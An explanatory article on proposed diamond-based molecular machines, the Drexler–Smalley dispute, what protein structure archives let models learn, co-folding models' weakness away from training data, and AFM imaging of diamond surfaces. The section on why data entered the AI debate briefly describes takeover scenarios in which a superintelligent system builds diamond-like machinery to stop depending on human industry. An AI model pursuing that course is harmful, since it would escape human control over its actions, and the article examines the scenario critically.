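# Scarcity of experimental data for non-biological molecular machinery

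## Molecular machines not made of protein, and the question of data

A molecular machine is a molecule, or a cluster of molecules, with parts that move in a repeatable way to do some task, such as carrying a load or joining smaller molecules together. Living cells contain many kinds, nearly all made of protein, some with RNA as well. Since the 1980s, a small group of engineers and chemists has proposed machines that would instead be made of stiff solids such as diamond. Other machines would assemble them by pressing molecules together at chosen points. Nobody has built one. Experimenters have measured a great deal about proteins but very little about these proposed machines, and this difference has become part of a dispute over how much an advanced AI could design from theory alone.

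The ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, is the best-known example of building by position. It holds a strand of messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene. At each step a carrier molecule docks with one amino acid attached, and it stays only if its three-letter code fits the three letters of the strand at that point. The ribosome holds the new amino acid against the end of the growing chain, the two react, and the strand shifts by three letters. A bacterial ribosome adds ten to twenty amino acids a second and adds a wrong one perhaps once in several thousand steps. It positions reactive groups without gripping single atoms, and it makes only one kind of link, the peptide bond. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) contrasts it with a proposed machine that could form several kinds of bond by changing the tool at its tip.

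### Bonds, radicals and surfaces

A covalent bond is a pair of electrons that two atoms share. In diamond, every carbon atom shares one pair with each of four neighbours. A double bond has two parts, a strong sigma bond along the line between the atoms and a weaker pi bond beside it. The pi bond depends on the two atoms facing the same way, so twisting one atom 90 degrees relative to the other breaks it.

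A radical is an atom or molecule with an unpaired electron, and most radicals react with almost anything they touch. Cutting a diamond or silicon crystal creates similarly reactive sites across the new face, because each surface atom has lost at least one neighbour and is left with an unused, or "dangling", bond. Experimenters usually cap these bonds with hydrogen, and the resulting hydrogen-terminated surface is fairly inert. To build on it, they must first remove a hydrogen atom at the chosen site, a step called abstraction, and then bring in the new piece before anything else reacts there.

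*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the engineer K. Eric Drexler's sequence for adding carbon to such a workpiece with a proposed tool. The tool ends in a vinylidenecarbene, a group whose outermost carbon atom has a double bond to the tool and two nonbonding electrons. A mechanical arm would move this carbon onto a strained double bond in the workpiece, where it inserts itself without an energy barrier. The carbon is then bonded to both the tool and the workpiece. The arm twists by 90 degrees to break the pi bond to the tool, then pulls to break the sigma bond. The design works only if the sigma bond breaks before the carbon's bonds to the workpiece do; otherwise, the tool pulls the carbon off again.

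### Energies and rates

Which bond breaks depends on energy, which is commonly measured in two units. Physicists use the electronvolt (eV), the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. Chemists prefer kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), the energy for about 6 × 10²³ molecules. One eV per molecule equals about 23 kcal/mol. Breaking a carbon–carbon single bond takes roughly 3.6 eV, or 83 kcal/mol.

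Most reactions also have a barrier, an energy that the reactants must gain before the reaction can proceed. To a good approximation the rate is

rate = A × exp(−E / kT)

where E is the barrier, T the temperature, k Boltzmann's constant and A an attempt frequency, often near 10¹³ per second. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 eV. A barrier of 0.5 eV then gives some 35,000 reactions a second, and a barrier of 1 eV gives one every two hours or so. Small errors in E therefore matter a good deal. Chemists speak of "chemical accuracy" when a calculation is within 1 kcal/mol, or 0.043 eV, of the truth. Even an error of that size changes the predicted rate about fivefold at room temperature, and about 700-fold at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

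### Two microscopes

This work uses scanning probe microscopes, which move a very fine tip less than a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) above a surface and build up an image line by line. The scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) measures the small current of electrons crossing the gap between tip and surface. The current falls about tenfold for each extra tenth of a nanometre, which makes the images sharp, but the sample has to conduct electricity. The atomic force microscope (AFM) measures the force between tip and surface instead, so it also works on insulators such as pure diamond.

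Both can move matter as well as image it. In 1990 Eigler and Schweizer, at IBM, used an STM at 4 K to position single xenon atoms on nickel. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Annotated Bibliography on Diamond Mechanosynthesis* lists this as the first experiment of its kind. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, which made the task easier, and the experimenters formed no covalent bonds. Nine years later Ho and Lee used an STM tip to bond carbon monoxide to a single chosen iron atom on silver at 13 K, though according to the bibliography, tunnelling electrons drove the reaction rather than mechanical force.

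### Drexler's proposal

Drexler first argued in *Molecular engineering* (1981) that the ability to design proteins would open a path to machinery that could position reactive groups with atomic precision. His popular book *Engines of Creation* followed in 1986. The updated edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, compares atoms to rounded beads whose bonds can break and form again. In a description that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, the central device, the "assembler", looks like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a tape and triggers the arm's movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring in groups of atoms, and the arm adds them to an unfinished structure, where they bond on contact.

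Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler as saying that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". They also quote a 1991 presentation in which he likened each tool to a single-shot stapler loaded with a few atoms. He said that because atoms in strong, stable materials either bond or do not, each step "either succeeds perfectly or fails completely".

*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, is the technical version, with calculations of thermal motion and friction and designs for bearings, gears and computers. A typical bearing is a shaft of diamond-like solid that turns inside a close-fitting sleeve. The bibliography lists it as the first book to describe building diamond-like solids by positional control. The method is usually called mechanosynthesis, which means building a structure by placing reactants to control where they react and using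 mechanical motion to make and break bonds. He later called the larger goal "molecular manufacturing" because "nanotechnology" had come to cover many other kinds of work.

Diamond is preferred because every molecule jiggles at room temperature. A nanoscale arm has to be extremely stiff to hold its position, and diamond is the stiffest material around, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*. The spread in a tip's position along one direction is the square root of kT/s, where s is the stiffness of whatever holds it. With s at 10 newtons per metre, the spread at room temperature is about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. With s at 0.1, it is 0.2 nanometres, and the tip could reach the neighbouring atom.

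Holding a molecule still also changes how often it meets other reactants, which chemists express as a concentration. In a 1994 review, whose abstract the Nanofactory Collaboration reprints, Drexler put the effective concentration of a mechanically held molecule above 100 moles per litre, while the concentration everywhere else could approach zero. For comparison, pure water contains about 55 moles per litre. The reaction should thus be fast at the chosen site and almost absent elsewhere. This is the physical core of the proposal. It is sound as an account of where a reaction happens, but it leaves open which of several possible reactions happens there.

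The word "diamondoid" has two senses, which causes some confusion. To most chemists, it means a hydrocarbon molecule whose carbon atoms form a small cage with the same structure as a piece of the diamond lattice; the simplest is adamantane, with ten carbon atoms and sixteen hydrogens. In the molecular manufacturing literature, it means any stiff covalent solid that resembles diamond, and some writers include materials with no carbon. Chemical suppliers sell adamantane, but a diamondoid bearing, in the broad sense, exists only as a computer model. The two senses overlap in some tool designs, where an adamantane cage serves as the rigid body that holds the reactive group.

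### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, argued that the assembler was impossible in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001). Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, posted the main passages to a mailing list. Smalley argued that the electrons holding atoms together respond to the exact position and identity of every nearby atom, so a machine that inserts one atom must also control all the atoms around it. He thought each atom would need its own manipulator. But the whole region is about a nanometre across, and the manipulators are themselves made of atoms, so they cannot all fit. This was the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that the atom being moved would bond to the manipulator, which often could not release it in the right place.

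Drexler replied with an open letter in April 2003, according to the Foresight Institute, a group promoting nanotechnology that he had co-founded and then chaired. He called the fingers argument a straw man and said he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, not manipulating atoms one by one. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter that December with three more, in which the debate improved.

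Smalley now granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing that works only in water can make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials of modern technology. He asked Drexler to describe any chemistry he had in mind that was as selective as an enzyme's and needed no liquid.

Drexler answered in Baum that reactions could be selected by controlling where molecules are. In his factories, conveyors and positioning devices would bring reactants together, instead of random collisions in a solvent, and molecules that never meet cannot produce side reactions. The atoms within each molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so they need no fingers to hold them. For "suitably chosen reactants", transition-state theory (the standard way to get a reaction rate from a barrier) indicated a million operations a second,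 with the reliability of a computer's switches. If an arrangement gave the wrong product, the designer would change the arrangement or choose another target.

Smalley still objected that a robot arm pushes in only a few directions, while the path from reactants to product runs through a space with many dimensions, because every atom involved can move. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of conditions and products that would work reliably was anything but "a very, very short list".

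The claim about fingers has not held up. Freitas and Merkle point out that many reactions involve only two reactants, one of which can sit on a surface while a single tip moves the other, and they cite Ho and Lee's experiment as a demonstration. They add that ribosomes could not work if sticking were a fundamental obstacle. Smalley's claim about water is weak too. Many enzymes keep working in organic solvents, and, as Drexler noted, manufacturers already grow diamond and semiconductors from vapour. In a 2004 letter, included in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler reported that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the view that controlled synthesis needs water. The only evidence for that search is his own account, but the chemistry supports his position.

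The ribosome shows that one family of positional reactions works, in water, after a very long period of evolution. Freitas and Merkle see no reason to expect that it is the only one, and they observe that a single working design would establish feasibility, while a proof of impossibility would have to exclude every design. They are right, but a factory needs a whole set of reactions that work with one another, and Drexler's figures applied only to reactants that were already well chosen. Finding out how many such reactants exist requires experiments. Almost nobody had tried them in 2003, so Drexler and Smalley both argued from general principles and from chemistry done in other settings. The silicon experiments of 2025 and 2026 have since given Drexler real support, though only on the narrow point of control. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics newsletter with an evident interest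 in the outcome, makes this argument and concedes that the repertoire of reactions remains small.

### Why data entered the debate about AI

Drexler's machines also appear in arguments about artificial intelligence. In some AI takeover scenarios, the best known of which is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, a system far more intelligent than people quickly designs diamond-like machinery and uses it so that it no longer needs human industry. Critics reply that neither people nor machines have the measurements needed to design such machinery. Both sides tend to speak of "data" as one thing, though a designer might lack at least three different things.

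*Known structures* are the positions of the atoms in objects that someone has made and measured. Biologists have had these for the ribosome in near-atomic detail since about 2000, but for a diamond-like bearing there are only coordinates from a computer model. Structures come to mind first because the well-known programs that predict protein shapes learned from them. However, they don't show how to make the object. The finished lattice of a diamond part is the same whatever order its atoms were added in, and perhaps very few orders would work.

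*Known reaction outcomes* fill that gap. Each record would list the tool, the site, the angle and depth of approach, the temperature, the product, how many attempts were made, and how many of them yielded that product. Drexler's carbon-placing sequence would need an entry for each kind of site the tool might encounter, since a step edge or a missing neighbour changes the energies. With such records, researchers could settle how long Smalley's list is.

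*Known failures* are attempts that went wrong, such as when a tool came back with its carbon still attached, a hydrogen left from the neighbouring site, or a tip broke. Scientists publish few of these. A model trained only on successes has no examples of where a method stops working, and it may predict success everywhere. Calculations can substitute for experimental data on structures and, to some extent, on outcomes. They are less able to substitute for data on failures, because chemists compute the side reactions they have thought of and often learn of the others only when an experiment goes wrong.

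## What the protein archives hold and why models can learn from it

The programs that predict protein structures learned from two public records. One holds a few hundred thousand measured structures, and the other holds billions of protein sequences, which list the order of the amino acids in each chain. Measuring a structure can take a laboratory months or years, while a sequence costs almost nothing. The programs work as well as they do because evolution left traces of the structures in the sequences.

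### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) opened in 1971 with seven crystal structures, according to *Improving Data Representation of Metalloproteins in the Protein Data Bank*. It had 437 protein-only entries in 1990 and 11,561 in 2000, according to *PDB Statistics* from RCSB PDB, the American group that helps run the archive. By 1 April 2026 the whole archive held 251,806 entries (RCSB PDB, 2026). Each entry gives the identity and three-dimensional coordinates of every atom that the experimenters could locate. Nearly all entries describe proteins or nucleic acids, and only 244 are classed as "other". Chemists who make small synthetic molecules deposit their crystal structures elsewhere, chiefly in the Cambridge Structural Database.

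About four in five entries come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow a crystal of the protein, record how it scatters X-rays, calculate a map of where the electrons are, and fit atoms into the map. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice and combine images of many thousands of copies. This method accounts for 13% of the archive but 54.5% of the structures that arrived in the first quarter of 2026, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026). Most of the rest come from nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses the magnetic signals of atomic nuclei to estimate distances between atoms in solution. All these methods average over many identical molecules. This works for proteins because cells can make as many copies as researchers need, whereas a reaction at one chosen site on a surface yields a single product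 molecule.

Depositors in every country use one shared system, OneDep, according to *Protein Data Bank Japan*. Most journals will not publish a structure that has no entry in the archive, so researchers usually deposit before they publish. RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* reports that 85.6% of the 20,974 structures submitted in 2025 came with a request to hold them until publication. Since 2008 crystallographers have had to submit their diffraction measurements along with the model, so anyone can check one against the other. Software flags atoms that sit too close together, bonds of unlikely length, and places where the model fits the data badly. Staff called biocurators then check the names and the chemistry.

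*Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis* describes how the archive's American managers had to repair a backlog of old entries with inconsistent formats, missing information and non-standard names before anyone could analyse the collection as a whole. The archive is still incomplete. More than a third of the entries contain a metal, but a structure alone does not show how many electrons the metal has lost, and a protein that would not crystallise has no entry.

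In 2017 a research office at Rutgers University estimated that replicating the archive would cost $12 billion. RCSB PDB's *Impact* now puts the cost above $20 billion, at an average of $100,000 per structure, and *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* puts it above $23 billion. At the same average, replicating the structures held in April 2026 would cost about $25 billion. The newer figures are the archive's own and rest on a single average price, so they are a rough guide to what protein scientists have invested. They are not estimates of what a useful archive of something else would cost.

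### The sequence collections

UniProt, run jointly by institutes in Britain, Switzerland and the United States, is the main catalogue of known proteins. It held 203 million entries in January 2026, according to UniProt (2026). The catalogue had recently shrunk because UniProt now keeps only "reference proteomes", which are complete protein sets from selected representative organisms. UniProt (2025) had announced a cut of about 43%. The removed sequences remain in UniParc, a broader archive with 1.05 billion entries.

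Larger collections come from metagenomics. Biologists extract all the DNA from a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents, sequence it together, and use software to pick out the stretches that seem to encode proteins. *MGnify Proteins* (2026), a collection at the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), listed 1.66 billion distinct sequences in July 2026, more than 6,000 for every measured structure in the PDB. The mid-2024 release was larger, with 2.5 billion, according to EMBL-EBI's *New MGnify Proteins web resources launched*.

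Researchers have studied few of these proteins individually. Even among the 576,073 sequences that UniProt's curators had reviewed by November 2026, only 21.2% had experimental evidence for the protein itself, according to UniProt (2026). For two thirds, the curators inferred the protein's existence from its similarity to a related protein. The AlphaFold Database also holds 241 million structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*, but these are a program's predictions and don't count as measurements.

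### How sequences reveal structure

When a protein chain folds, amino acids far apart along it can end up touching. Suppose one such pair is a positively charged lysine (K) and a negatively charged glutamate (E). Their attraction helps hold the fold together. If a mutation turns the lysine into a second glutamate, the two repel each other, the protein becomes less stable, and the organism may leave fewer offspring. A further mutation that turns the original glutamate into lysine restores the attraction. Over millions of years, related species end up with K and E or E and K at those positions, and seldom with two of the same.

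Researchers work backwards from this pattern. They collect the same protein from many species and align the sequences so that matching positions form columns. Then they look for columns that change together. Here is an invented alignment of eight short sequences, in which G, A, S, V and I stand for five other amino acids:

| Species | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
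|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | K | A | V | E |
| 2 | G | K | S | V | E |
| 3 | G | K | A | I | E |
| 4 | G | K | S | I | E |
| 5 | G | E | A | V | K |
| 6 | G | E | S | V | K |
| 7 | G | E | A | I | K |
| 8 | G | E | S | I | K |

Position 1 never varies, so it cannot reveal a partner. Positions 2 and 5 always change together. A standard measure of this is mutual information:

MI = Σ p(a,b) × log₂[ p(a,b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

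Here p(a) and p(b) are the frequencies of two amino acids in their own columns, and p(a,b) is how often they occur together. For positions 2 and 5, the pairs K–E and E–K each have a frequency of 1/2, as does each letter in its own column, so the sum is 2 × 1/2 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. For positions 2 and 3, all four combinations occur a quarter of the time, as they would by chance, so the sum is zero. The best guess is therefore that positions 2 and 5 touch.

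Eight sequences would be far too few in practice. A protein of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of columns. If every column were split four and four, like position 2, about one pair in 35 would match perfectly by chance, giving about 140 false contacts. Common ancestry adds to the problem. If species 1 to 4 all inherited K–E from one ancestor and species 5 to 8 inherited E–K from another, one change at both positions could explain the whole table. A useful alignment therefore needs many sequences that are not closely related.

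Correlations also spread. If position 2 touches 5 and position 5 touches 9, then 2 and 9 will tend to vary together without touching. To separate direct contacts from indirect ones, researchers fit all the pairs at once with a model of this form:

P(sequence) ∝ exp[ Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

The term hᵢ describes which amino acids position i favours by itself, and Jᵢⱼ describes which combinations positions i and j favour once the model has accounted for everything else. Pairs of positions with large J values are usually in contact. A long enough list of contacts leaves the chain few ways to fold. In 2011 Debora Marks and colleagues used such lists to compute the approximate folds of fifteen proteins without starting from the known structure of a related protein.

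### Why the examples carry over

Natural selection has tested an enormous number of proteins, and genomes hold the results. A protein sequence from a living organism almost always folds and does its job well enough, because organisms with a broken version of an important protein tend to die out. Genomes also hold some indirect evidence about failures. In the table, chance alone would put K at both positions in two of the eight species, but none of them has this combination. A combination missing from thousands of varied sequences probably does not work.

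This evidence comes only from proteins that evolved under the conditions in which organisms live, mostly in water, through small changes to older proteins that already worked. It includes no reactions on bare diamond or silicon in a vacuum.

Proteins also suit machine learning because they are built from few kinds of parts. Nearly all consist of the same twenty amino acids, joined by the same peptide bond. What a model learns from leucine packed against valine in one protein can apply to thousands of unrelated proteins. The PDB therefore provides far more training examples than it has entries. At around 300 amino acids per entry, its 216,000 protein structures contain some 65 million examples of an amino acid in its surroundings, though many are near-duplicates.

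Ligands, the small molecules that bind to proteins, have no such alphabet. Most drugs are ligands, and chemists can make them in a practically endless variety of rings and branches. Ligands also do not evolve along with the protein, so they have no alignments of their own. They are a good test of how a structure predictor performs without either advantage.

### What happens away from the training data

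AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that came close to experimental accuracy for many single proteins in 2020, depended on both records. John Jumper and colleagues, who published the details in 2021, trained it on structures that the PDB had released by April 2018. They added about 350,000 sequences that had no measured structure, using structures predicted by an earlier version of the network. To predict a structure, the program first searches the sequence collections for relatives of the protein. Accuracy fell sharply when it found fewer than about 30, so "orphan" proteins, which have few known relatives, remained a weakness. Finding more than about 100 brought little further gain.

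*Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024) tested newer programs and found that AlphaFold 3 relied heavily on diverse alignments, while two similar programs, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, did not. All three are "co-folding" models, which predict a protein and its ligand together, and they had trouble when a ligand sat in its pocket in a way unlike their training examples.

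To examine this problem, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, assembled a benchmark called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 protein–ligand complexes. The PDB released these complexes after 30 September 2021, the training-data cutoff for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. For each complex, they found the most similar one in the training data, using a score that combines how well the two pockets match with how much the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. A prediction passed if it placed the ligand's atoms within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their measured positions, by a root-mean-square average, and reproduced the ligand's contacts with the protein.

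All four programs did worse as similarity fell. To test whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, the team gave a conventional docking program the measured shape of each pocket and had it place the ligand by approximate physics. It did about equally well at every level of similarity. The team also tried crude copying, placing each new ligand to match the ligand of the nearest training complex. For familiar complexes, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3, at least when they judged only the ligand's position.

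AlphaFold 3 modelled the shape of the pocket accurately in 92% of cases, and the other programs did nearly as well. The errors were mostly in how the ligand sat inside the pocket. Most of the successes at low similarity involved ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, such as common cofactors. This is close to a controlled comparison, since the same program succeeded on the part of the problem with plentiful data and often failed on the part without it.

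Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the programs "largely memorize ligand poses", which puts it a little strongly, because the programs still get a fair share of unfamiliar complexes right. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three newer models on 90 of the least familiar ligands in the benchmark. The table compares those results with the same models' scores on FoldBench, a more general test with 526 protein–ligand cases. The two tests also differ in other ways, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful.

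| Model | Correct on FoldBench | Correct on least familiar ligands |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix (newer version) | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 55.3% | 15.6% |

Jang and colleagues then combined the internal representations of all four models. This raised Protenix to 25.6% on the unfamiliar ligands and ESMFold2 to 28.9%, the same as AlphaFold 3 alone. There were 90 of these ligands, so ESMFold2's improvement was one extra correct answer.

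More training data has not solved the problem either, at least when the new examples resemble the old ones. Boltz-2 had access to over 25,000 more PDB entries than its predecessor, Boltz-1. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the extra entries made more of the test cases familiar but did not noticeably improve accuracy on the unfamiliar ones. Researchers study the same targets repeatedly, and the largest cluster in the benchmark is 171 crystal structures of one coronavirus enzyme with different small molecules attached.

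Two results suggest otherwise. *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026) describes a model from Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the company reported a 50% success rate for IsoDDE in the least similar group of Runs N' Poses, against 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. That would be a large advance. But the model is proprietary, and Scientific American reported that scientists working on open tools had to guess how to match it. Until outsiders can test IsoDDE or learn what it was trained on, it is weak evidence about how much a model can improve without more data.

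The second result comes from *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, which tested three co-folding models on ligands of Mac1, another coronavirus enzyme, and found accurate poses even for ligands unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold 3 put the ligand's centre within 2.5 ångströms of the right place in 94% of cases, against 83% for a conventional docking program. However, all 557 complexes involve one enzyme, and crystallographers had already deposited many structures of it with small fragments bound. Predicting how new molecules bind in such a well-documented pocket is useful for drug design, but it requires much less extrapolation than moving to a new kind of chemistry.

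A model would be safer to use outside its training data if it reliably flagged predictions that were likely to be wrong. Co-folding models give each prediction a confidence score. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, checked these scores for seven models, using sets of 25 predictions per complex from each model. In about three quarters of the sets, the predictions were all right or all wrong. In the rest, the most confident prediction was correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for one chosen at random.

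Broster and colleagues had more success with a simple measure of how closely the 25 predictions agreed. The predictions differed from one another by an average of 0.3 ångströms when all were correct and 3.1 ångströms when all were wrong. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction from different complexes, the measure would rank the correct one higher about 87% of the time, against 76% for the confidence score. It also did better than similarity to the training data, so reliability depends only partly on that similarity. Models sometimes agree on a wrong answer, however, and finding out how often requires measuring a fair number of true structures.

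### What a dataset for other machines would need

A dataset for machines made of diamond-like solids would consist mainly of reaction outcomes, and the protein record suggests that it should concentrate on a small set of parts. If many laboratories used the same few molecular tools on the same few kinds of surface site, a model could use each result to help predict the others, much as it can use leucines in some proteins to help predict how leucine behaves in others. Tools that each group designed for itself would have too few examples for a model to learn from, as rare ligands do.

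The experiments in that small set should test the same tool at many kinds of site and under many conditions, including with the tip slightly misplaced. Another thousand attempts at one easy site would add little, as the experience with Boltz-2 suggests.

Experimenters would also have to record failures deliberately, because a positional reaction missing from the literature may never have been attempted. Protein researchers can learn something from combinations that never appear in nature, since evolution has had ample opportunity to produce them. Positional chemistry also has no easily collected natural record comparable to the billions of protein sequences. Quantum-chemical calculations are the most likely substitute, but approximations in the theory introduce errors, so experiments would still have to check the results.

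The PDB's rules would transfer fairly easily. Journals could require researchers to deposit each experiment in a common format, including the raw microscope images and force measurements along with their interpretation. The raw data matter more here than for proteins, since the product is often a single molecule that nobody can collect and analyse again. Finally, the organisers should hold back some experiments for testing and grade them by their similarity to the rest, as Škrinjar and colleagues did. Otherwise a model could score well by recognising reactions it was trained on.

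## What has been measured on diamond surfaces

To build at chosen positions on a diamond surface, an experimenter needs to see where the atoms are before and after each step. Images of single atoms on hydrogen-terminated diamond date from the 1990s. Imaging them on bare diamond, where new carbon would have to bond, took much longer. In 2024, a group in Tokyo published what it calls the first observation of individual carbon atoms on that surface.

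### Rows of paired atoms

Most of this work concerns the crystal's (001) face, which is equivalent by symmetry to (100) and appears in papers under either label. A carbon atom on a freshly cut (001) face has two neighbours below it and two dangling bonds. Neighbouring surface atoms move together in pairs, called dimers. One dangling bond from each atom forms a sigma bond between them, and the remaining two overlap to form a pi bond. The dimers line up side by side in long rows separated by trenches.

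In *Atomic observation on diamond (001) surfaces with non-contact atomic force microscopy* (2024), Zhang, Yasui and colleagues calculated the distance between the two atoms of a pair using density functional theory (DFT), the most common approximate method for calculating the energies of molecules and solids from quantum mechanics. They obtained 1.39 ångströms, which is the same as the carbon-carbon bond length in benzene and lies between those of an ordinary single bond (1.54) and a double bond (1.34).

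On the hydrogen-terminated surface, each carbon in the pair carries one hydrogen and the pi bond is gone. Le, Einaga and colleagues (2020), in *First-principles calculation study on the stabilities of the (100) and (111) surfaces*, calculated that the distance between the paired carbons then increases from 1.37 to 1.62 ångströms in diamond with a little boron added. They also calculated that the hydrogen-terminated surface is lower in energy than the bare one by about 1.9 eV per surface atom. Stray hydrogen would therefore greatly lower the energy of bare diamond, so experimenters keep it in a very good vacuum. A surface with two hydrogens on every carbon and no pairs was only 0.06 eV per surface atom above the lowest-energy one, so real samples may well contain some of it.

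### Why diamond is hard to image

Pure diamond is an insulator, but a layer of hydrogen makes its surface conduct, which helps explain why STMs resolved individual atoms on the hydrogen-terminated face before the bare one. On the bare face, the paired atoms are very close together and some of their electrons spread out along the row. Because an STM detects electrons, it tends to show the row as a stripe instead of separate atoms.

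The tip is another source of trouble, because its last few atoms determine how sharp the image is and often change during an experiment. On silicon, an experimenter can repair the tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the sample, which leaves silicon on the end of the tip. Diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Sung, Oberg and colleagues (2024) add in *Identification of defects and the origins of surface noise* that diamond surfaces are often rough, which destabilises the tip further.

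Despite this, Stallcup, Aviles and Perez reported atomic resolution on diamond films with scanning tunneling microscopy (STM) in 1995, and Nützenadel and colleagues achieved it on the hydrogen-terminated surface a year later. In 2001 Bobrov, Mayne and Dujardin imaged insulating diamond by choosing energies at which electrons could enter it. More STM studies of both surfaces appeared up to 2005.

Nimmrich and colleagues reported the first atomic-resolution AFM images in 2010, covering both the clean and the hydrogen-terminated surface. Zhang and colleagues credit them with seeing individual hydrogen atoms, but write that nobody had detected single atoms of the diamond itself before 2024. Both claims to be first can be true if the 2010 images of the clean surface showed its repeating pattern without separating the two carbons in each pair.

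### The Nottingham project

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was a critic of diamond mechanosynthesis before he tried it. In 2005 he told a panel of its supporters that nobody had carried out even the most basic step, removing one hydrogen atom from diamond, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. He still thought the idea was worth testing. In August 2008 the Nanofactory Collaboration announced that a British research council had awarded him £1.53 million over five years for a project called "Digital Matter? Towards Mechanised Mechanosynthesis", due to start that October.

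Moriarty's group worked on diamond for only the first year of the project. He later described the work in an e-mail to the blogger titotal, who quotes it in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Ten months of work produced "no more than a few, poorly resolved" AFM images. STM images of diamond already existed, but the group wanted to drive reactions with mechanical force and considered AFM a prerequisite. It then moved to silicon, where it used a tip to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth.

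Moriarty had given much the same explanation earlier. Asked about the diamond programme at a 2013 conference, he said that diamond surfaces are very difficult to image and to create, the Foresight Institute reports. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), notes made for a study of nanotechnology as a possible catastrophic risk, he called silicon more promising because large, flat areas with few defects are easier to prepare on it. An experimenter heats a silicon sample to about 1,200 °C by passing a current through it, then lets it cool.

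The group never had images good enough to attempt a reaction, so the project is no evidence about whether carbon would stay where a tool put it. It is good evidence about how much preparation diamond needs, since an experienced and well-funded group gave up within a year. Titotal went further and inferred that only one group had ever imaged the surface, and that mechanosynthesis on diamond was therefore impractical. The STM record already contradicted the first claim, and the Tokyo results have since weakened the second.

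### Forces on single carbon atoms

Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, worked at room temperature in ultra-high vacuum. They heated a diamond film to 1,040 K to clean it while keeping its hydrogen, then to 1,290 K to drive the hydrogen off. Their AFM had a silicon tip on a small vibrating beam. Attraction from the surface lowers the beam's frequency, and in their images of clean diamond the shift was 24 hertz out of roughly 160,000. They recorded this shift at different heights and subtracted the part due to long-range attraction to work out the force from the atoms nearest the tip.

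The choice of a silicon tip was important. Many of the best AFM images of molecules come from tips that end in carbon monoxide, which hardly bonds to anything and is repelled at close range. A simulation indicated that such a tip would not resolve the individual carbon atoms on clean diamond. A silicon tip has dangling bonds of its own and can bond to a single carbon atom, so the attraction rises steeply over each atom.

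| | Measured | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum attraction, hydrogen-terminated | 0.3 nN | 0.29 nN |
| Maximum attraction, clean | 2.7 nN | 3.35 nN |
| Spacing of hydrogen atoms in a pair | 2.45 ± 0.18 Å | 2.47 Å |
| Spacing of carbon atoms in a pair, clean | 2.17 ± 0.22 Å | 1.39 Å |

A nanonewton (nN) is a billionth of a newton. The ninefold difference in force between the two surfaces is strong evidence that the tip bonds to bare carbon and not to carbon capped with hydrogen. The beam lost energy only on the clean surface, which suggests that atoms there shift as the tip approaches. The calculated force on clean diamond is about a quarter too high, which is reasonable agreement given that nobody knows the exact shape of a real tip and the calculation had to assume one. The team slid the measured curves sideways until their peaks lined up with the calculated ones, so the comparison does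 not test the distance at which the bond forms.

The image shows the paired carbon atoms more than 50% farther apart than the calculation does. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the way an AFM works. Each carbon's free orbital leans away from the other atom in the pair, so the pull on the tip is strongest slightly outside the atom. The image shows the two places of strongest pull, not the two nuclei. When the team simulated a tip crossing a pair, those places were 2.10 ångströms apart, which agrees with the measured spacing to well within the measurement error.

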